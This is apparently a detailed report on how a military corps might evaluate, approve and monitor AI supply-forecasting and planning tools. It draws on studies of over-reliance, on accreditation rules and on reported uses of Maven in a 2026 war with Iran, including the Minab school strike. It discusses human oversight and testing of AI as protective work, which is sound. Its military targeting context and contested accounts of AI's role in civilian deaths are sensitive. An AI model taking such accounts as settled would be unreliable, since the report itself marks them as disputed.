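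The result applies only weakly to a planning staff. A cadet could check the advice against a picture in seconds, whereas a planner may need an hour to check whether a supply estimate is plausible. The cadets also worked alone and had little or no command experience. The study is good evidence that future officers don't follow AI blindly in a simple task, but the corps can't use 8.3 percent as an estimate of its own planners' rate.

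### The nurses and nursing students

The nursing study that Alderson cites is closer to the corps's problem because its participants had to weigh many pieces of evidence. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who ran the study, describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The students and nurses rated how concerned they were about each intensive-care patient. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and with both the percentage and the notes.

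Performance was how much higher participants rated emergency patients than other patients. The most misleading predictions reduced it by 96 to 120 percent. A 100 percent reduction would mean that participants rated both groups the same, and a larger one means they worried more about the non-emergency patients. These figures cover only the most misleading predictions, so they don't show how much harm the tool would do on an average day.

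The AI performed poorly on some cases that the nurses handled easily alone, and its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases too. Morey and his colleagues conclude that the nurses couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and that laziness wasn't the cause.

The exact percentages won't carry over to a headquarters. Most of the participants were undergraduates, each worked alone, and a patient's records are easier to read than an enemy's intentions. How they went wrong is more relevant. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed the other evidence on the screen. The planning module's "62 percent chance of success" is also a single prominent number that sums up evidence few people will read. The analyst should test whether planners still notice a flaw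 in a plan when the screen shows a high chance of success.

A staff might catch mistakes that an individual misses, because officers argue with each other. It might also agree on a wrong answer faster if several officers have read the same draft. Natali et al. (2026) found that a simulated AI improved results on logic puzzles for both individuals and groups, and helped weaker performers most. Puzzles are too different from planning to show which effect is more likely in a staff, so the corps should run the planted-flaw test on whole staffs as well as individuals.

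### Which remedies work

Common methods for improving reliance have a mixed record. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that such methods helped in seven, made reliance worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. The corps should therefore try any method in its own planted-error test, comparing planners who use it with planners who don't.

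Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they often make people accept more advice, whether it is correct or not. In the nursing study, adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) recounts experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It also cites evidence that explanations can help when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the person's.

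Citations have a similar weakness. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, they adopted correct advice in 77 percent of the cases where they needed it, compared with 34 percent when they saw no support. But they were also much worse at resisting wrong advice. They kept their own correct answer in only eight of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. These numbers are small, and physicians who found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think its citations supported it.

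The planning module should still cite its sources, because planners need them to check facts. The analyst should pair some of the planted errors with real documents that seem to support them. A planner who only checks that a citation exists will miss these errors.

A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). That label gave no information about accuracy, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, and it was reasonable for them to believe the label. A planner could just as reasonably believe a false "95 percent confident". Before showing such figures, the analyst should check that answers marked 95 percent are right about 95 percent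 of the time, including when some of the reports are false.

Training is promising, but the cadet study doesn't show which part of it works. The Patriot crews were trained too, and their training made them less likely to question the system. Confidence alone doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability tended to reject good advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs and notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour. The corps could plant errors in the first day's training exercises and reveal the answers straight afterwards, so that planners learn which kinds of mistake the module makes before they come to depend on it.

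The same report describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If planners can approve a draft with one click but must fill in a form to change it, the corps can fix that without any training.

One possible safeguard is to ask planners to decide before they see the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better with both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI working alone. In the corps, drafting three full courses of action first would take 12 hours and remove much of the reason for having the module. Planners could instead spend half an hour writing down the main risks and at least one option of their own. They could then compare these with the module's drafts,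 though nobody has tested whether half an hour is enough.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a quicker method. Before judging an AI's plan, some people identified the assumptions behind its steps, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort, and combining the two exercises didn't help further. But people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a corps that chose between the exercises by asking planners which they preferred would probably choose the less effective one.

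These participants were online workers reviewing texts such as product-review summaries and meeting minutes, so the size of the effect may differ for officers. The method is still worth trying because it takes little extra work. Mission analysis already requires officers to list their assumptions, and they could do the same for each draft from the module.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Supporters of these tools often say that errors are tolerable because a human reviews every plan before anyone acts on it. This sometimes works well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used AI for 5,264 readings. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, but only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Human reviewers can also know things that no document contains,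 such as how tired a brigade is.

But the result depends on the reviewer's ability to recognise an error, and the pathologists were looking at the tissue itself. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes another study of medical images, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones.

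Razin and Alexander write that the Patriot crews had both the ability and the time to examine the tracks, see that they weren't missiles and stop the engagement. This didn't protect the aircraft, because the crews had learned to trust the system.

In the corps's own figures, a module with 90 percent accuracy gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the planners who review its answers reduce this to 85. Under deception, the module gets 500 wrong and the planners reduce this to 385. Having planners review the answers is better than letting the module decide alone, but under deception the same planners would have made only 200 mistakes without the module.

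The best reply to the claim is therefore to ask how many planted errors the reviewers catch. If they catch few, the corps can change the review. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports its researchers' advice to make checking faster and easier. An engineer in the headquarters could look up each bridge in the engineers' own records instead of reading the module's summary, and a simple program could recalculate every march time. The reviewer also needs enough time, and the authority to send a draft back even when the commander is waiting for it.

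The corps can then replace "a human will review every plan" with a requirement it can test. For example, it could require reviewers with 30 minutes per draft to find at least 90 percent of planted errors that would make a plan unworkable, and to reject no more than 10 percent of sound drafts. The chief of staff should set those numbers, since they trade off dangerous mistakes against lost time. Reviewers also need retesting, because planners who rarely work without the module may lose the skill to notice its errors.

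## Turning the evidence into a decision on approval

The corps chief of staff must decide whether planners may use the two modules in operations, and on what terms. The analyst supplies a recommendation, the test results and a list of remaining doubts. Each country has its own rules on what this evidence must contain and who may sign the approval.

### Who may approve a tool

The main American rule for models and simulations is Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), which replaced a 2009 version. Under this instruction, an accreditation authority approves each model for a specific intended use. The authority can be a person or an organisation, so a corps's chief of staff could approve the ammunition forecast. The combat simulation is harder to approve locally because an American corps can't validate its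 simulated enemy by itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately.

The instruction also requires the analyst to record at least the version, the intended use, the pass marks, the tests and who ran them, the sources and dates of the data, the limitations and assumptions, and the authority's decision. Analysts should use the templates in Military Standard 3022 as far as practicable. The instruction cites an edition from April 2012, so those templates were not designed for today's language models.

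In Britain, the level of approval depends on the risk, under the Ministry of Defence's governing directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A project team rates each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of harm. The organisation that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies, and severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent under secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

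The rating describes the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, so it is easy to set too low. A team that lists "an officer reviews every plan" as a safeguard can lower the rating, and with it the level of approval required, without knowing whether officers catch errors. In the corps's planted-error test, planners who had the right answer abandoned it 70 percent of the time when the module gave a wrong one. The analyst should put measurements like this next to each safeguard before anyone sets the rating.

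JSP 936 also forbids the ministry from adopting a system if the problems of assuring it leave too much risk. Where AI replaces human work, a team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people it replaces. The directive gives route planning as an example.

The public version of JSP 936, Part 1, dates from November 2024, and its cover note describes it as a target that projects may not yet fully meet. It was still the main framework in October 2025, as the defence minister Pollard told Parliament in *Defence* (2025). The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so an analyst should check for a newer edition. Part 2 contains a toolkit for rating risks, but *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence AI teams, lists it as unavailable to the public.

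NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles don't include pass/fail thresholds, so a headquarters still has to decide how reliable an ammunition forecast must be. In late 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard that might help.

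### Where rules for simulations fit language models badly

Instruction 5000.61 defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. The analyst can validate the ammunition forecast in this sense by comparing it with the number of shells that battalions fired, but the definition doesn't fit a draft plan, because a plan proposes actions rather than describing the real world.

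The American rules on testing AI leave the same gap. The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024) has some sensible requirements. For example, testers must keep a set of test cases that developers never see, and the set must allow for erroneous inputs. But as issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, so it would cover the corps's ammunition forecast but not the planning module's drafts. The department plans to add generative AI when test methods mature.

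The Department of Defense published guidance on testing during development two months later, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department office responsible for the guidebook, describes methods for assessing AI as "still emerging."

An approval under instruction 5000.61 identifies one version of a model. A combat simulation may stay the same for years, but suppliers replace language models every few months. Suppose the corps needs 70 days to test the planning module fully and must install each new language model within 30 days of its release. The staff would then use each model for 40 days before the results arrived. The approval should therefore name the exact version and be suspended when that version changes, until the analyst has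 repeated an agreed set of tests.

Language models also accept almost any request. A river-crossing simulation cannot be used for anything else, but an officer can ask the planning module whether the enemy's government is about to fall, and it will answer even though nobody has tested it on that question. Tired staff working at night can easily ignore a written limit, so the builder could replace the empty text box with a short menu of approved tasks. The staff would lose some useful improvisation, but the analyst would know which tasks to test.

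Suppliers' secrecy is the hardest problem to solve from inside a headquarters. JSP 936 requires teams to document where all of a system's training and test data came from, even if they bought the system. The developers of leading language models seldom disclose their training data in that much detail, so a headquarters that applied this rule literally could approve almost none of them. However, the directive allows for cases where a team has good reasons for not seeing everything, in which case it should find another way to understand the system well enough.

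*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on workshops with industry, discusses letting the supplier write its own part of the safety argument and show the buyer only what that part promises. This protects trade secrets, but the buyer has to trust the promise without seeing the details behind it. An independent auditor with access to those details would make the promise more credible.

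The corps can learn a lot without seeing inside the module, because planted errors and staff trials require only its outputs. But these tests won't reveal whether the training data included a past campaign, or whether the supplier changed the model without notice. The contract should therefore fix the version, require notice of changes, state the date on which the training data ends, and let the corps share its test results with other headquarters. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that JSP 936's duty to monitor performance has not yet turned into concrete contract terms.

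### Whether the testers are independent and numerous enough

Someone other than the tool's builder, and preferably other than its keenest user, should check the evidence. For major American weapons, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation does this. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the test office exists because of concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed.

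In May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to be cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He wrote that a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He expected to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025). Former officials thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (Defense One, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025).

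A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. The staff also told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws. They have an interest in arguing for more posts, but the staffing figures support their account of the workload.

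GAO counted 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. In land warfare, the field closest to the corps's tool, the number fell from 19 to 4 and then rose to 5. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The 45 posts therefore cover about four programmes each, up from three before the cuts. If the list had stayed at 265, each post would cover almost six.

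The armed services may still test programmes that are off the list, but those programmes lose the independent check. The gap in independent testing is widest for programmes that the Pentagon wants quickly. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one fast-track route, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The office has also removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress have demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

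There are so few independent testers that a corps shouldn't count on an outside office to examine a planning tool that one headquarters has set up for itself. The corps's own analyst works for the chief of staff, who may be eager to have the tool. A sensible precaution is to borrow an analyst from another headquarters to repeat a sample of the tests, and to attach that analyst's unedited comments to the recommendation.

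### The push for speed

Testers are also under pressure to finish sooner. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The department reasons that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement, presumably including instruction 5000.61. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decision support, including campaign planning.

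A presidential memorandum of June 2026 continued the pressure. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the memorandum also made AI assurance one of its four pillars but didn't assign the work to an office or direct funding to it.

Congress also included a subtitle on AI in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). For 2027, a draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models and an update to the policy on AI-enabled systems. The committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, as MeriTalk reports, but the House and Senate then had to agree on a common text. An analyst should check the final 2027 act before relying on either provision.

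The case for fielding a module quickly is strong where the existing method is poor. When the corps's staff forecast ammunition by hand, a battalion runs out of shells in 10 percent of 72-hour periods. Over the 20 such periods in 60 days of fighting, three battalions would have six shortages (0.10 × 3 × 20). With a module that just met the 5 percent pass mark, they would have three. If testing delayed that module by 60 days, the battalions would have three more shortages than if they had used it from the start.

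A headquarters can also learn things from using a tool that it doesn't learn from tests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want command centres to adopt these tools during real operations, so that staffs gain experience and software engineers get feedback. They would also send data and evaluation teams to the combatant commands to help. They report that the XVIII Airborne Corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, yet by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. This is good evidence that staffs and engineers can improve a weak tool by working with it. It doesn't show that the corps should have started using Maven in a war, because the disappointing start came in a test, where failure did little harm.

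The supply module shows what can happen without a test. If the corps had used the first version in a war, and its guns had fired as much as in the latest exercise, all three battalions would have run out of shells within the first 72 hours. That is as many shortages as the 60-day delay would cause, but with all three battalions short at once, none could have covered for another.

Kane and Chaudhry agree with the Pentagon that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They argue that a rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because if nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then work around it. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading projects. Removing rules may therefore not be enough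 to produce working tools quickly.

A corps can learn more from real operations when its mistakes become visible sooner. A bad supply forecast shows up within three days, but a corps may lose a brigade to a bad plan without being sure that the plan was to blame. Fielding early and learning from use is therefore reasonable for the supply module, after a test long enough to catch gross errors, but not for the planning module, whose users can learn more safely in exercises.

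### An assurance case for the corps's tool

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence for American defence AI around explicit claims. This format helps a commander see which claim would fail if one piece of evidence were wrong, which is hard to see from a folder of test reports.

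Suppose the builder has refitted the supply module to the recent rate of fire, and the module now subtracts the rounds each battalion has probably fired since its last stock report. The analyst has tried this version in new exercises by several formations with the same guns and software. Four staffs have also taken part in a crossover trial of the planning module. The case might then look like this:

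| | Supply module | Planning module |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Logistics officers can rely on its 72-hour forecasts and truck schedules, and battalions will run out of shells in no more than 5 percent of periods | Planners can base the courses of action they show the commander on its drafts without producing worse plans |
| Argument | It causes fewer shortages than forecasting by hand, a separate program checks every schedule, and shell counts expose errors within three days | Its facts are correct, plans made with it are as good as plans made without it, and planners catch its mistakes |
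| Evidence | No shortages in 120 battalion-periods; an average of 400 hours on the road, against 420 for the staff's own schedules | No invented facts in 60 drafts from 60 scenarios; plans rated 0.5 points higher on average, with a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 2.6; planners who were right accepted wrong advice 70 percent of the time |
| Remaining doubt | Rates of fire may rise in a war, and the enemy may destroy roads or plant false reports | Plans could be worse by more than the permitted one point, and most of the module's errors might get past the staff |

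The supply module's evidence supports its claim. With no shortages in 120 periods, the true rate is probably below 2.5 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/120)). Battalions in the same exercise tend to fire heavily on the same days, so the 120 periods count as fewer than 120 independent ones, but 59 independent periods without a shortage would meet the 5 percent mark. The doubt about war remains, because exercises cannot show how fast the guns will fire against a real enemy, however many are run.

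The argument for the planning module has three parts, and the evidence supports only the part about facts. The interval for plan quality extends below −1, so the trial can't rule out an unacceptable loss of quality. The planted-error test contradicts the part about catching mistakes. Checking another 1,000 drafts for invented facts would not fix either problem.

A narrower claim is easier to support. Suppose each of the four staffs found at least one option in the module's drafts that it had not considered, and the judges rated most of those options workable. The analyst could then claim that the module is a useful source of ideas for planners who check each idea they use.

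People can disagree about how much evidence a claim needs. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* reports that objective criteria for accepting an assurance case are hard to find, so two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case. It helps to have the borrowed analyst argue against the case before the chief of staff reads it.

### Approve, approve for limited use, or refuse

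The chief of staff approves the supply module for exercises and operations, with routine review. A logistics officer looks over each schedule before the trucks leave but doesn't recalculate it by hand. The module's performance in war remains in doubt, so for the first weeks of any fighting the corps will raise each battalion's reserve from 25 to 50 percent of the forecast. Approval on these terms is acceptable because mistakes will soon be visible, the larger reserve gives the corps time to correct them, and the staff can return to its six-hour manual method if the module fails.

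The planning module gets approval for limited use. It may suggest options, but planners may not present its drafts as courses of action. The approval has four conditions:

- Planners write down the main risks and at least one option of their own before they open the module's drafts.
- The software hides the simulation's success rates and prevents anyone from copying a draft into an order.
- An engineer checks every bridge, and a separate program every march time, in any suggestion that the planners keep.
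- The approval covers one version and expires after the next exercise.

The engineer's check follows JSP 936, which recommends extra review by a relevant expert when AI supports important or risky decisions. At the next exercise, the analyst can test whether planners are protected from the module's mistakes if they write down their own option first. The chief of staff could lift the limits if reviewers caught at least 90 percent of planted errors that would make a plan unworkable and a larger trial showed no unacceptable loss of quality.

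Limited approval can fail if a tired staff retypes a suggestion almost word for word and presents it as its own plan, because the staff is then using the module in the way the chief of staff declined to approve. If the corps can't enforce the conditions, the analyst should recommend approving the module only for exercises.

The staff has also asked to let the planning module send movement orders directly to the brigades. The chief of staff refuses, because the change would save a few minutes per order but remove the last person who could notice that a bridge is too weak. The chief should also tell the staff what evidence could change the decision, so that it doesn't just ask again after the next software update. Here, the module would first need full approval for drafting plans. Then, over many exercises, its orders would have to contain dangerous errors no more often than orders written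 by officers.

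## Watching the tool after it enters service

The chief of staff approved the supply module because of its results in exercises with the corps's current guns, software and data feeds. If any of these changes, those results may no longer apply, even though the module's screen looks the same. The analyst therefore keeps testing after approval, and the staff needs a way to quickly stop using the module if its performance gets worse.

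### Why an approval goes out of date

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon can no longer test an AI system once and deploy it forever, because generative models change constantly.

A headquarters may also lose a model for reasons unrelated to the model's performance. On 4 March 2026, four days into the war with Iran, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its technology for autonomous weapons. BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* reports that the administration was moving to replace Claude in Maven with OpenAI's technology. By May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had raised the number of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

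Changes in the data are harder to notice. Suppose one battalion in the invented corps starts reporting its ammunition in pallets instead of rounds. If the supply module reads 40 pallets as 40 rounds, it will send trucks to a battalion that already has plenty.

The enemy also adapts. If the optimiser sends the trucks down the same road every night, enemy artillery may soon be waiting for them.

### Running the tool beside the old method

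At first, the logistics officers keep making their own forecasts and schedules, and the trucks follow those. The module works on the same data in the background. The officers don't see its forecast until they have finished their own, because otherwise they might copy it.

Over 30 exercise days, three battalions provide 30 periods of 72 hours. That is too few to compare shortage rates, since the corps would expect about three shortages at the old rate of 10 percent and one or two at the required 5 percent. But the analyst can compare both forecasts with the number of rounds each battalion fired in each period, which gives 30 comparisons. If the module's forecasts are usually closer and never dangerously low, the trucks can start following its schedules.

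The officers spend six hours on each schedule, so the corps should decide in advance when parallel running will end. For the planning module, the analyst can ask a few planners to work on some problems without it and have judges rate both sets of options blind.

### What to log and which outputs to review

For every output, the log should record the software version, the data the tool used and their dates, the request, and the full answer. It should also record who read the answer, which source documents they opened, what they changed, and what the commander decided. The log should include rejected advice too, so that the analyst can check whether planners were right to reject it.

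Each day, a program picks ten outputs at random, and an officer who didn't work on them checks each against the original documents. The choice has to be random because planners report only the errors they notice.

### How long a doubled error rate can stay hidden

Suppose 5 percent of the planning module's outputs contain a mistake, and the rate rises to 10 percent. The analyst wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of reviews is then

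[(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 149

The formula uses 1.645 instead of the 1.96 in the staff trial calculation because only a rise matters here. At ten reviews a day, 150 reviews take 15 days.

If the module produces 100 outputs a day, the staff receives 1,500 in those 15 days, and 150 of them are wrong. The reviewers see about 15 of the wrong outputs, leaving 135 unreviewed. In the planted-error test, planners ended up with a wrong answer in 76 percent of the cases where the module was wrong. At that rate, about 100 mistakes would remain in the staff's work, compared with about 50 before the rise. The separate checks on bridges and march times would catch some of them, but the corps could plan and fight an entire river crossing within the same 15 days.

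The formula is an approximation, because the number of errors must be a whole number. If the analyst raises the alarm at 13 errors in 150, the risk of a false alarm is about 4 percent and the chance of detecting the rise is about 75 percent. If the analyst raises it at 12 errors, these figures are about 7 and 83 percent.

The staff would notice a larger deterioration sooner. If the error rate jumped to 25 percent, 16 reviews would be enough, with three errors as the limit. Reviewing 50 outputs a day would also shorten the 15 days to three, but at 20 minutes each, the reviews would take almost 17 hours of officers' time a day.

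### Repeating a fixed test set after every update

The analyst can catch a rise in errors caused by an update before the staff uses the new version. The analyst keeps a set of perhaps 300 questions and short orders, with known answers or pass marks, and runs it overnight on each new version. The set includes the earlier tests for invented facts, broken limits and false reports, along with every serious mistake the module has made in service.

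The analyst should compare the old and new versions item by item. Each may get 15 items wrong, but the old version's mistakes may be scattered while nine of the new version's concern ferries. A corps that is about to cross a river should reject the new version, despite the equal scores.

The vendor should never see the test set, and the analyst should replace some of the items regularly in case they leak. The set can't detect a new reporting format or enemy tactic because its documents never change, so the daily reviews of real outputs are still necessary.

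### Limits that trigger suspension

The corps sets limits before the tool enters service, when nobody is depending on it to finish tonight's plan. The duty officer needs the authority to suspend a module without waiting for the chief of staff. For the two modules, the limits might be:

| What the staff finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The software version has changed without notice | Suspends the module until the analyst has repeated the fixed test set |
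| A battalion fires over 25 percent more than forecast two days running | Returns to forecasting by hand |
| A mistake that makes a plan unworkable gets past the reviewers and into an order | Suspends the planning module until the analyst finds the cause |
| Reviewers find 13 or more errors in 150 outputs | Reviews 150 more over three days, and suspends the module if the second sample also reaches 13 |

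The limit on firing would have helped with the first version of the supply module. The guns fired 50 percent more than the module forecast, so the staff would have returned to hand forecasts after 48 hours. The battalions would not have run out of ammunition until 60 hours, which would have left enough time for a truck to make the four-hour round trip.

The limit on errors requires a second sample because the risk of a false alarm adds up over time. A year has about 24 periods of 15 days. If each has a 4 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the year is about 60 percent, even if the module never gets worse.

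### Why outcomes teach so little

Analysts can't judge the tool by victories alone, partly because a good plan can fail. Even if the southern crossing is the better choice, with a 62 percent chance of success, it may still fail, and the corps never learns how the northern crossing would have gone.

There are too few operations for luck to average out. If a corps succeeds in four out of five operations with the module, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 28 to over 99 percent.

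Damage reports add more uncertainty. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data that Kane and Chaudhry cite. That figure doesn't measure what the strikes achieved.

Assessing the damage can also be politically difficult. Egypt Independent reports that an earlier Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of damage to Iran's nuclear sites angered the White House by undermining President Trump's account of how effective the strikes had been. The agency's director later lost his job. An analyst should therefore keep the first version of every damage report and its later revisions.

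The analyst can learn more by scoring the many small predictions behind a plan than from a single victory or defeat, even though the predictions aren't independent. Before an operation, the planning module might predict when each brigade will arrive, which bridges will still stand and where the enemy will send its reserve. If the log contains 40 such predictions, the staff can check most of them within days.

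### What Maven did in Operation Epic Fury

American officials have confirmed that they used AI in the campaign. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, as saying on 11 March that advanced AI tools could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

The next day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave more detail at a Palantir conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said Maven combined radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action for the strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. These tasks are tactical and do not amount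 to campaign planning.

Accounts differ on what the language model did. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, discuss a sworn Pentagon declaration about Grok, another company's model, in Maven's workflows. An analyst would need to know which tasks each model performed on each day.

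CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but officers may have spent longer on each, because many people work at once and staffs may prepare targets long before a war.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to an Associated Press investigation (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 people killed, most of them children, while *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives an independent count of 157, including 123 children.

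The school had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Air Force Times cites satellite images that show a new wall separating the two by 2016, and the school had its own website. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. If that is right, the missile hit where it was aimed, and the error was in choosing the target. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

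Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed sources:

- Central Command used target coordinates based on outdated DIA data, according to a person familiar with the preliminary finding whom WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites.
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the strike planners missed the note, and the military's systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises.
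- The failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, an official told the outlet behind a report that KEYT carried.

None of these accounts establishes the allegation that AI chose the school. Critics have claimed more generally that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and civilian deaths. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on similar sources. But these denials are also anonymous, and they date from March, before the military's independent investigator reported to Central Command in April.

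Human error also doesn't rule out a role for AI. People may have failed to update a database, and software may then have copied the outdated entry into a list of targets. Semafor points out that human reviewers who saw only that entry would have had little reason to doubt it.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November elections.

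### What the September hearing heard

On 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its report, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Their argument agrees with the experiments on reliance, but it is general and doesn't show what happened at Minab. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, none representing the Pentagon. They came from three advocacy groups or institutes, a think tank and a university.

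A bill from July would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If the reports about Minab are right, this check could have failed there, because the outdated DIA data might have counted as the non-AI source. A better rule would also require the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

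### Records that would settle AI's part

An analyst with access to the military's files could probably settle most of the question with these records:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who or what first proposed the site as a target? | The target's file, with the author and date of every entry |
| Did AI rank it, describe it or recommend striking it? | Maven's log for the site, with model versions, inputs and outputs |
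| Could Maven have found the analyst's note? | The system that held the note, and a list of the data feeds Maven received |
| What did the human reviewers check? | The images and documents they opened, and how long they spent |
| Did anyone raise a doubt? | Messages, requests for new images, and checks against the no-strike list |

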